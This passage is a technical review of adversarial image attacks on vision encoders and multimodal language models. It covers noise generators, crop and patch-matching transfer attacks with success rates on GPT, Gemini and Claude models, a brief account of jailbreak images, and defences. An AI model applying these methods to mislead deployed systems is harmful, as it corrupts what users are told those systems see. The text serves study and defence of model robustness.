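Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, defend ImageBind by first passing each picture through a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE compresses an image into a short code, adds some randomness, and reconstructs the image from the code. Because it has learned to produce natural pictures, it should reproduce the objects and lose the perturbation. The full defence generates ten versions, runs the whole system on each, and takes the most common answer.

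They tested it on the illusions that Zhang, Jha and colleagues had released for ImageBind. The table gives the percentage of images generated by BindDiffusion that a classifier assigned to each label.

| Treatment | Attacked image, target label | Attacked image, correct label | Clean image, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 42 |
| JPEG | 0 | 25 | 37 |
| Random geometric distortion | 0 | 32 | 36 |
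| VAE, one version | 0 | 22 | 43 |
| VAE, vote of ten | 0 | 43 | 46 |

When the attacker doesn't expect a defence, JPEG alone reduces the rate of the target label to zero. The VAE's advantage is in restoring the correct label, and it comes mostly from the vote. A single redrawn version restores the correct label 22% of the time, less often than JPEG or a random distortion. Ten versions raise the rate to 43%, but Akbarian and colleagues did not give the random distortion ten votes, so the comparison doesn't show that a VAE is the better way to clean an image. In a test with generated text, which has no labels to count, drawing more versions made no significant difference.

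Their estimate of the added computing time also favours the defence. They put the overhead below 2% by comparing the VAE's 0.3 seconds with the whole system's 18.3 seconds. But a vote of ten requires running the encoder, the generator and the classifier ten times, which is roughly ten times the computation.

Akbarian and colleagues describe their evaluation as black-box, with an attacker who cannot optimise through the VAE, but in one experiment the attacker has the VAE and includes it in the search. They counted an attack as successful if its cosine similarity with the target reached 0.8 within 3,000 steps. Attacks generally succeeded in fewer than 1,000 steps without the VAE, but none succeeded with it, and most of those ended below 0.19. The threshold is strict, since attacks on the undefended system had changed the generated picture at an average similarity of 0.52, but 0.19 would also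 fall short of a much lower threshold.

Akbarian and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it, but only with one fairly simple attack. They attribute the attack's failure partly to the VAE disrupting the flow of gradients. If so, effective perturbations may still exist, and the search may have failed because it had no good direction to follow. Two common ways around this problem are to average the gradient over many random redrawings and to compute it as if the VAE left the picture unchanged, but they report trying neither. They mention that MagNet, an earlier autoencoder-based defence, remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted to it. JPEG compression also blocks the gradient, and Zhang, Jha and colleagues got past it by substituting a smooth approximation.

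## Zhang et al. 2025: a trained generator of targeted noise, and attacks on commercial models

The attacks described so far need a new search for every picture. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) instead trained a neural network that takes a target image and produces noise in a single pass. When the attacker adds this noise to another picture, CLIP should give the result an embedding close to the target's. Zhao and colleagues' image-to-image attack, MF-ii, has the same goal. (Xu and colleagues cite the version of *AnyAttack* published in 2025.)

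### How the generator works

A frozen CLIP encoder E (ViT-B/32) turns the target image x into an embedding z of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. A second network F, the only part that Zhang and colleagues trained, turns z into noise the size of a picture, with no value beyond 16/255. This budget is twice Zhao and colleagues'. The attacker adds the noise to an unrelated picture x_r, the carrier, so that

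$$E\big(x_r+F(E(x))\big)\approx E(x).$$

F receives no information about the carrier, so the noise for a given target has to work on any picture. An ordinary search has an easier task, because it can fit the noise to one picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) also aims at reusable noise, which should work on pictures that played no part in computing it. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for an LVLM.)

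Zhang and colleagues pre-trained F on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the internet, without using the captions. Each image in a batch serves as a target, and the other images, in shuffled order, serve as carriers. Let zᵢ be the embedding of target i, and let zⱼᵃᵈᵛ be the embedding of a carrier that has received the noise for target j. The loss for a batch of n images is

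$$\mathcal L_{\text{Pre}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp\big(z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau(t)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(z_i\cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau(t)\big)}.$$

This is CLIP's contrastive loss with altered images in place of captions. The loss is lower when the noise brings a carrier close to its own target and keeps it away from the other targets in the batch. Training adds each noise pattern to five carriers, which makes F less likely to rely on the content of any one of them.

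The temperature τ(t) falls from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 steps. When it is 1, a wrong pair whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's adds about 11% more to the sum. At 0.07 it adds about four times as much, so training increasingly concentrates on the targets that F confuses. Zhang and colleagues trained for 520,000 steps on three GPUs, each processing 600 images per step. That is about 936 million images, or more than two passes through the collection.

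They then fine-tuned F for 20 epochs on each task's data set. For retrieval they used a two-part loss. The first part, also used in pre-training, rewards matching each target to the right altered image, and the second rewards matching each altered image to the right target. For classification and captioning they maximised the cosine similarity between zᵢ and zᵢᵃᵈᵛ.

In the strongest version, fine-tuning also uses two extra image encoders, one of them from the EVA family. The noise then has to bring the carrier's embedding close to the target's in three encoders instead of one, although F's input still comes only from CLIP. The victim models BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 also have EVA encoders, so they are somewhat related to the surrogates.

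### Results on open models

The carriers were 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and each task had 1,000 targets. Zhang and colleagues compared AnyAttack with MF-ii, MF-it, and two attacks on image classifiers, SU and SASD-WS, which they adapted to match embeddings. The table gives the better of the two adapted attacks for each victim. For CLIP, the figure is the average of six recall rates (at 1, 5 and 10, in both directions of search), counting the target's captions as correct. For entailment, it is how often the model, given an altered image and the target's description, chooses the label that would be correct for the target. For the other models, it is the CIDEr score of the victim's caption against the target's captions, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

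| Victim and measure | MF-ii | Best adapted attack | AnyAttack, CLIP only | AnyAttack, extra encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, recall (%) | 1.05 | 20.86 | 26.23 | 35.88 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, recall (%) | 0.83 | 15.22 | 17.34 | 33.66 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images, recall (%) | 0.95 | 14.64 | 15.21 | 33.18 |
| Entailment, accuracy (%) | 6.5 | 24.8 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| BLIP, CIDEr | 3.4 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
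| BLIP-2, CIDEr | 3.6 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| InstructBLIP, CIDEr | 3.4 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, CIDEr | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

AnyAttack with the extra encoders has the highest score in every row, but much of its lead comes from those encoders. Without them, it scores lower than SASD-WS on entailment and on all four captioning models. None of the other attacks had the extra encoders, so the comparison doesn't show how much a trained generator improves on a separate search. The fairest comparison is between the CLIP-only generator and SU, which uses the same single CLIP encoder. The generator beats SU in retrieval and entailment and is about level with it in captioning.

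The absolute rates are modest. A correct caption for the target ranks first for 14.8% of the altered images on CLIP ViT-B/16 and 12.0% on the two larger versions, even though all three models are closely related to the surrogate. BLIP's replies scored 13.0 against the target's captions, compared with 133.3 on clean MSCOCO images in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different samples, but the gap suggests that few of BLIP's replies described the target well.

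In ablations on retrieval, networks that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on the task's own data did much worse than pre-trained ones. The choice of loss also mattered. On CLIP ViT-B/16 with the extra encoders, the two-sided loss gave an average recall of 35.88%, against 25.81% for the cosine loss.

### Zhang and colleagues' test on Gemini and GPT

Zhang and colleagues also sent altered images for 100 MSCOCO targets to two commercial models through their APIs. They asked each model to rate a text as highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image, and counted either of the first two answers as a success. On this measure, AnyAttack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini.

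The victim model thus judges whether the attack on it worked, and the question already names the content that the attacker wants it to find. A model that detected a faint trace of a dog under a landscape might leave it out of a description but still call the word "dog" partially relevant. However, the models don't seem to have chosen these answers at random. MF-ii and MF-it scored between 0% and 2% on the same test, so pictures with ineffective noise rarely passed. SASD-WS scored 5% on Gemini and 28% on GPT-4o mini. The ten-point gap between SASD-WS and AnyAttack on GPT-4o mini could be partly chance, since the test used 100 images.

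The abstract also claims that the attack transfers to Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot. The evidence is a set of selected replies from their public web pages, which show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

### Retests of AnyAttack

Four later studies ran AnyAttack as a baseline for their own attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) presented M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) presented FOA-Attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) presented PRAF-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended FOA-Attack into IAU-FOA in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*.

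All four use a stricter test than Zhang and colleagues did. The victim model describes the altered image and the target image separately, without any hint of what to look for, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the rating reaches a threshold. The table gives AnyAttack's success rates in percent, all at a budget of 16/255.

| Test | Images | Criterion | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
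|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | at least "partially relevant" | 38 (4o mini) | 31 (1.5 Flash) | – |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 0.3 | 42 (4o) | 48 (2.0) | 23 (3.5) |
| *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* | 1,000 | 0.5 | 8.2 (4o) | 6.1 (2.0) | 4.6 (3.5) |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 (4o) | 0.4 (2.5) | 0.6 (4.6) |
| Jia and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 (5.5) | 0.4 (3.5 Flash) | 0.6 (Opus 4.8) |

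Some of the fall between the second and third rows must come from the threshold, because the victims are the same. But the threshold can't explain the drop in the rate on GPT-4o from 8.2% to 0.9% between the third and fourth rows. The researchers probably used different trained versions of F, and a generator fine-tuned for one data set may do badly on another. Their instructions to the victim also differed, since Wang and colleagues limited each description to 20 words.

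Rates for MF-ii, Zhao and colleagues' method, vary even more between studies. Li and colleagues reported 2% on GPT-4o with a very large CLIP encoder as the surrogate. The FOA-Attack study reported 39.7% with the same surrogate, despite a stricter threshold, but only 5.3% with CLIP ViT-B/32. Zhang and colleagues used ViT-B/32 in their comparison of MF-ii with AnyAttack. With the larger surrogate, MF-ii beats AnyAttack on GPT-4o by more than 30 points, reversing the order Zhang and colleagues found. An attack's score in a paper that proposes a competing attack is therefore weak evidence of how well it can work.

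AnyAttack's clearest remaining advantage is speed. Wang and colleagues report that it takes microseconds per image, compared with 105 seconds for M-Attack and 245 seconds for FOA-Attack. These times exclude pre-training, which an attacker has to do only once.

### M-Attack: matching random crops

Li and colleagues began by examining failed attacks. Much of the noise from earlier attacks looked almost uniform, with no recognisable detail of the target. When those attacks failed, the victim models often gave vague replies containing words like "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues put the share of such replies at around 20%, which fits the range of 6% to 29% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the range for Gemini 2.0 was 45% to 76%.

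M-Attack goes back to a separate search for each picture. At every step it cuts a random crop from the altered image, enlarges the crop to full size, and moves its embedding towards that of the target or a crop of the target. With f_k for the surrogate encoders, c and c′ for random crops and x_t for the target, the search solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{c,\,c',\,k}\Big[\cos\big(f_k(c(x+\delta)),\,f_k(c'(x_t))\big)\Big],$$

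where 𝔼 denotes an average. Each region of the picture ends up in many different crops, so the noise can't depend on the exact layout of the whole image. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP.

Without cropping, the search brought the altered image closer to the target on the surrogates, but the result hardly transferred. Zhao and colleagues' MF-it showed the same pattern. Rotating or shifting the picture, which also removes part of it, worked fairly well in place of cropping, but changing its colours did not.

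With a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. These rates fell to 82%, 46% and 5% at a budget of 8/255, and to 26%, 11% and 1% at 4/255. Models that reason at length before answering were no safer, with rates of 94% on o1 and 35% on Claude 3.7 in its thinking mode. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning didn't help because it takes place in text, while the vision component stays the same.

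Their second measure tests how much of the target's detail appears in the victim's description. They labelled each target with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many matched the description. On GPT-4o, 82% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% matched at least half, and 13% matched all. The headline rate of 95% therefore includes many replies that have the target's general theme but miss most of its content.

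### Matching parts of the picture

The attacks that followed M-Attack also match patch tokens or the encoder's intermediate layers. FOA-Attack groups the patch tokens of each image into a few clusters, then pairs the clusters of the altered image with those of the target. If C_ab is 1 minus the cosine between cluster a of the altered image and cluster b of the target, it looks for the cheapest pairing,

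$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{a,b}C_{ab}\,\pi_{ab},$$

where π_ab is the share of cluster a that it assigns to cluster b. The attack then changes the pixels to lower this cost. Every cluster has to find a partner, even one with no real counterpart in the other image. IAU-FOA relaxes that requirement for clusters that match poorly.

PRAF-Attack starts with a coarse version of the target and adds detail in three stages. It also matches features from intermediate layers, choosing those whose gradients agree best with the gradient of the final embedding. M-Attack-V2, from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, keeps M-Attack's crops but uses several at once to make each step less noisy.

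Wang and colleagues ran these attacks on the same 1,000 pairs of images with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1 | 23.0 | 44.2 | 27.9 | 44.2 | 52.7 |
| FOA-Attack | 71.2 | 27.6 | 46.9 | 32.1 | 50.7 | 59.1 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 83.9 | 36.9 | 63.0 | 43.8 | 64.5 | 70.2 |
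| PRAF-Attack | 92.5 | 60.8 | 81.3 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 76.5 |

Newer GPT and Gemini models resist all four attacks better than older ones, but M-Attack succeeded more often on newer Claude models. In the FOA-Attack study, which used the same threshold, M-Attack succeeded on only 6.0% of images with Claude 3.5 and 8.9% with Claude 3.7, far below its rates on Claude 4.6 and 4.7. The studies may have used different surrogates for M-Attack, since the later ones add encoders from outside the CLIP family, so the newer Claude models are not necessarily weaker. But the low rates on Claude 3.5 are clearly not evidence about its successors.

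Intermediate layers contribute most to PRAF-Attack's results. When Wang and colleagues removed them in a test on 100 pairs, the success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%.

### How strict is "success"?

On the scale Wang and colleagues gave their judge, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme, 0.5 to 0.7 means that they have the same subject but details are missing or the perspective differs, and 0.8 or higher means that they should be closely related. If Li and colleagues' judge used a similar scale, their threshold of 0.3 counts an attack as successful even when the victim model names a different subject on the same theme. They reported a 95% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-4o, while the two studies that used a threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 images reported 60.3% and 68.1%.

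Wang and colleagues also rescored their own attack at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| 0.6 | 81.4 | 40.8 | 50.5 | 60.0 |
| 0.7 | 73.7 | 31.8 | 41.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 25.5 | 30.7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the success rate on GPT-5.4 by more than two thirds. The first row matters to an attacker who wants a model to see a dog instead of a car, and the last row to one who needs the model to describe a particular scene in detail. Accidental matches are not a problem, because attacks that don't work score close to zero even at 0.5.

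### Models released in 2026

Jia and colleagues tested the newest models. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, the small open LVLM InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. With 1,000 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and GPT-4o as the judge at a threshold of 0.5, IAU-FOA succeeded on 69.6% of images against GPT-5.5, 77.6% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 82.2% against Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026 they repeated the test on five more models, and the attack succeeded on 61.4% of images against GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6% against GPT-5.6 Terra, 55.7% against GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6% against Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

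The August figures are more trustworthy because Jia and colleagues did not use the five August models to tune the attack. They chose its main settings by trying them on 100 pairs with the six commercial models in their main test, so the attack was tuned using those models' replies. The average success rate was 66.7% on the August models and 75.0% on the first six, so the attack still works well on models it was not tuned for.

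An ablation by Jia and colleagues on 100 pairs suggests that the progress since M-Attack comes from patch matching and from random changes of brightness and colour during the search. Removing patch matching lowered the average rate from 85.5% to 69.2%, and removing the random changes lowered it to 67.5%. Li and colleagues had found colour changes a poor substitute for cropping, but these changes evidently help when combined with patch matching. Better surrogates don't explain the progress, because M-Attack averaged 34.8% on the first six models when Jia and colleagues gave it the same five encoders.

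Simple defences weaken the attack but don't stop it. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%, and DISCO, a trained network for cleaning images, lowered it to 58.7%. JPEG compression had weakened Zhang, Jha and colleagues' ordinary illusions far more. Noise that has to work on five encoders and under changing light probably depends less on the fine detail that JPEG discards.

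Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report still higher success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their attack covers parts of a picture, records how a model's description changes, and concentrates the noise on the regions that affect the description most. It succeeded up to 93% of the time when an open model supplied the descriptions, and up to 97% when the model under attack supplied them. These are best cases, so they can't be compared with Jia and colleagues' averages.

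The two researchers describe the visibility of the noise by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which they keep above 30 decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, this ratio is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r},$$

where r is the root-mean-square change per value. A ratio of 30 decibels corresponds to an r of about 8. Noise that changed every value by the full 16 steps would have a ratio of only 24 decibels.

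Almost all the evidence on 2026 models comes from researchers presenting a new attack. The studies are also not fully independent, since Xiaojun Jia worked on FOA-Attack, PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA. No test covers a commercial model released after August 2026.

### Weak and failed transfer

How well an attack transfers depends on the setting. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were optimised on but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder. Partial transfer occurred only between nearly identical models, such as two training stages of the same model.

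The difference in goals may explain the contrast with M-Attack and its successors. A feature-matching attack makes one picture resemble another, and separately trained encoders have all learned to recognise what the other picture shows. A jailbreak image has to make the language model behave in a certain way, and different models may not share a visual pattern that causes that behaviour.

The choice of surrogate can also make feature-based attacks fail. Mei and colleagues made untargeted adversarial images by attacking the encoders of two open LVLMs, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, with a budget of 16/255. The images did little damage to the captions of other open models. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of visual attacks on shopping agents, gives success rates on GPT-4o of 13% and 16% with each of two surrogates alone, 41% with both together and 45% with four. In a smaller test on encoders,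 the rate was 82% on CLIP and between 39% and 52% on three others. The paper describes these numbers as rounded and preliminary.

Changing one object in a picture is harder than changing the whole scene. The two attacks in *ADVEDM* (2025) are designed to change individual objects while controlling the details. On GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, with 100 images and a budget of 16/255, their success rates were about 20% and 30% lower than in tests where the attacker had partial access to the victim model.

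The success rate also varies with the type of picture. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), the success rate on Claude 3.7 for chest X-rays was 31% with M-Attack and 83% with M-Attack-V2. For satellite and aerial images, the rates were 48% and 73%.

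## Which parts of the vision encoder are vulnerable

Several attacks on commercial models worked better when they matched an encoder's patch tokens or intermediate layers as well as its final summary of the image. The five studies that Xu and colleagues cite mostly attack the encoder's output as a whole, so they provide little evidence about where in the encoder the damage occurs. Later studies compared attacks on different parts of the encoder and measured their effect on open LVLMs. These attacks are untargeted and use the encoder's weights but not the language model's.

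### Features, relations and meaning

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, built an attack called VT-Attack from three losses. The feature loss measures how far each patch token has moved. If vᵢ is patch token i of the clean image and v′ᵢ the same token of the altered image, it is

$$L_{\text{feature}}=\sum_i D(v_i',\,v_i),$$

where D is either the squared distance or the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

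The relation loss relies on the fact that patch tokens from the same object tend to lie close together. The attack sorts the clean tokens into clusters and then pushes each altered token away from the centre cᵢ of its original cluster:

$$L_{\text{relation}}=\sum_i D(v_i',\,c_i).$$

A token can move away from its old position and still be near its old neighbours, which the feature loss alone doesn't prevent.

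The semantics loss uses the class token z′ of the altered image and the text embedding g(t) of its caption:

$$L_{\text{semantics}}=\frac{1}{1+\cos(z',\,g(t))}.$$

VT-Attack maximises the sum of three losses, one of which rises as the image moves away from its caption. It uses 1,000 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on Otter, an LVLM with a CLIP encoder. The researchers judged by hand whether each answer was wrong. The end-to-end attack in the first row works through the whole model instead of just the encoder.

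| Attack | Captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 81.2 | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| Semantics only | 86.0 | 31.5 | 65.7 |
| Features only | 88.4 | 69.8 | 78.4 |
| Relations only | 89.2 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| All three | 91.4 | 71.5 | 82.8 |

The relation loss contributes slightly more than the other losses. In captioning, it was the best single loss on six of eight LVLMs, usually by a tiny margin. If D is the squared distance, the gradients of the two patch-token losses are 2(v′ᵢ − vᵢ) and 2(v′ᵢ − cᵢ), which differ only by twice the gap between the clean token and its cluster centre. Once a token has moved much further than that gap, both losses push it in nearly the same direction, which would explain the similar results.

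The semantics loss is the weakest, especially on general questions such as whether the image contains a pen. But its success rate depends less on how many objects the image contains.

### Patch tokens and the class token

Mei and colleagues tested the choice of token more directly with VEAttack, which lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered patch tokens. The table shows results on LLaVA 1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Captioning is scored by CIDEr on MSCOCO, and question answering by percent accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

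| Target and measure of distance | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Class token, cosine | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Class and patch tokens, cosine | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Patch tokens, cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |
| Patch tokens, Kullback-Leibler | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 |
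| Patch tokens, Euclidean | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

With cosine similarity, attacking only the patch tokens works best in every column. LLaVA leaves out the class token, so an attack on that token uses some or all of a limited budget to change a vector that the language model never receives. In ALBEF, too, the best target depended on which vectors the later stages used.

Mei and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an attack on the class token disturbs the n patch tokens:

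$$\frac{\|\Delta Z_{\text{patch}}\|}{\|\Delta z_{\text{class}}\|}\le\frac{3+\epsilon_V}{\sqrt n},$$

where they take ε_V to be much smaller than 1. The idea is that the class token draws about 1/n of its content from each patch. When the attack follows the gradient back, each patch token moves by roughly 1/n of the class token's movement, and n such movements have a combined size of √n × 1/n, or 1/√n. For 256 patches the limit is about 0.19.

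The experiment is better evidence than the proof, which greatly simplifies the encoder. The proof covers one attention layer, leaves out the other operations in a transformer layer, and assumes that changes keep their size through all earlier layers. It also assumes that the class token attends almost equally to every patch, although attention is useful because it can favour some patches over others. The constant 3 requires a weight matrix of norm 1, but Mei and colleagues measured a norm of 1.23 in the encoder's last layer. With that value, their formula gives a constant of about 3.97 and a limit of 0.25.

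The distance measure matters as much as the choice of token. In captioning, the class-token attack with cosine similarity does more damage than the patch-token attack with either of the other measures. Mei and colleagues describe cosine similarity as consistently the best, but on VQAv2 at 4/255 the Kullback-Leibler divergence beats it by five points. VT-Attack uses measures other than cosine for its patch tokens, so VEAttack's lead over it in captioning may come from the difference in measure.

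On MiniGPT-4, the class token was a better target than the patch tokens. Attacking the class token lowered the CIDEr score from 94.0 to 5.4, while VEAttack, which targets patch tokens, lowered it to 10.0. (The paper's text gives 13.7 for VEAttack, but the class-token attack is stronger either way.) MiniGPT-4 uses a Q-Former as its projector, so the argument from LLaVA's design applies less directly.

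### From the encoder to the answer

Even a large change in the patch tokens has to pass through the projector. Mei and colleagues prove that a linear projector can't remove it. If the tokens change by ΔZ and the projector multiplies them by the matrix W, then

$$\|W\,\Delta Z\|\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z\|.$$

The smallest singular value, σ_min(W), is the least factor by which W stretches any vector. If it is above zero, every change in the tokens also changes the language model's input. This is plausible for LLaVA, whose projector turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096 and so has enough dimensions to preserve every direction. Mei and colleagues measured σ_min(W) at about 0.597 on LLaVA 1.5.

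The proof requires a single matrix, as in the original LLaVA, whereas LLaVA 1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them. A Q-Former has no such guarantee. The inequality also doesn't show whether the answer will change, because it holds even for harmless edits, such as slightly brightening the picture, after which the language model would normally give the same reply.

Whether the damage affects the model's answer therefore has to be measured. The next table compares VEAttack with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD had white-box access to all of LLaVA 1.5 and optimised each image for one task. OK-VQA questions also require knowledge from outside the image.

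| Attack | Captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD, made for captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD, made for VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD, made for OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

VEAttack does more damage than any APGD image made for a different task. On captioning, it also does more damage than APGD images made for captioning, but on each set of questions, APGD images made for that set do more damage than VEAttack.

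A white-box ensemble attack by Schlarmann and Hein beats VEAttack on both kinds of task. It lowered the captioning score to 3.1. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, it lowered accuracy from 37.1% to zero, while VEAttack left 10.1%. VEAttack is faster, taking 8.5 hours on the captioning test compared with 41.9 for the ensemble. As with Co-Attack, an attacker who can optimise for the final output does better than one who can only move the embedding.

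The abstract's figure of a 75.7% drop in question answering is the average over three LVLMs on TextVQA. On VQAv2, the average drop was 45.2%, compared with 59.9% for VT-Attack. Mei and colleagues suggest that question answering degrades less than captioning because the language model attends more to the user's words when answering a question. A model can also guess many answers without the picture, particularly to yes-or-no questions.

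Adding the language model's hidden states to VEAttack's objective barely helped the attack and took almost four times the computation. The captioning score went from 7.1 to 7.3 on MSCOCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30K. At this budget, damaging the encoder is evidently enough to ruin most captions.

*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) concludes that resistance to attacks lies in the language model, not in the encoder. It traces attacks on 200 photographs through every layer of the encoder and the language model using the logit lens, a method that translates a model's intermediate vectors into words. The language model amplified the corrupted signal in susceptible images and suppressed it in resistant ones. This conclusion is compatible with Mei and colleagues' results, because damage to the encoder's output can be necessary for an attack without always being sufficient.

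### Inside the attention layers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for the weakness in the encoder's attention layers. Each of these layers computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key sets an attention weight aᵢⱼ, and token i then receives

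$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where vⱼ here stands for the value of token j. The weights determine which tokens the information comes from, and the values carry the information itself.

To locate the weakness, Kim and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each combination of four components (attention weights, queries, keys and values) and four groups of layers (early, middle, late and all). Each perturbation moved its component as far as possible from its clean state, measured by cosine similarity. They then compared the language model's last hidden state with and without the perturbation, just before the model begins its answer. A low similarity means the perturbation had a large effect on the language model.

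The table shows this similarity and the percentage of attacks that succeeded in a classification test. It includes results from a later revision for Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder does not come from CLIP.

| Target | LLaVA 1.5, similarity | InstructBLIP, similarity | Qwen2.5-VL, similarity | LLaVA 1.5, success | InstructBLIP, success | Qwen2.5-VL, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, middle | 0.757 | 0.839 | 0.900 | 88.3 | 67.5 | 80.2 |
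| Queries, middle | 0.926 | 0.730 | 0.872 | 35.8 | 92.3 | 92.1 |
| Keys, middle | 0.825 | 0.739 | 0.878 | 48.0 | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| Values, early | 0.851 | 0.838 | 0.889 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 90.3 |
| Values, middle | 0.410 | 0.733 | 0.856 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| Values, late | 0.917 | 0.814 | 0.865 | 36.2 | 66.4 | 91.6 |
| Values, all layers | 0.977 | 0.902 | 0.892 | 21.8 | 40.5 | 88.9 |

On LLaVA 1.5, the values in the middle layers are clearly the most vulnerable part as measured by similarity. On InstructBLIP, attacking the middle-layer queries and keys works almost as well as attacking the values, and on Qwen2.5-VL, attacking the values in any group of layers gives a success rate near 90% or above. Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the middle layers combine local details into larger features before the encoder passes them on.

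They conclude that vulnerability is concentrated in the middle values and that some other components are robust. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the middle values are a good target for this kind of search. Targeting the values in all layers, including the middle ones, succeeds only 21.8% of the time on LLaVA 1.5. The search with this broader objective failed to find a perturbation that was available within the same budget and succeeds 93.6% of the time.

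Mei and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They attacked only the final patch tokens, with a quarter of Kim and colleagues' budget, and lowered the captioning score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 from 119.2 to 6.5. The encoder's output is therefore not robust when the attacker can fit the noise to each image.

### One perturbation for many images

Kim and colleagues' perturbations are universal, meaning that the attacker adds the same noise to every picture. Their final attack, VEV-UAP, finds the noise δ by solving

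$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|X|\,|L|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l\in L}\Big[1-\cos\big(V_l(x+\delta),\,V_l(x)\big)\Big],$$

where V_l(x) holds the values in layer l, L is the chosen set of middle layers, and X is a set of 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The budget is 16/255. Computing the noise for LLaVA 1.5 took 3.19 hours, against 20.42 hours for universal attacks through the whole LVLM.

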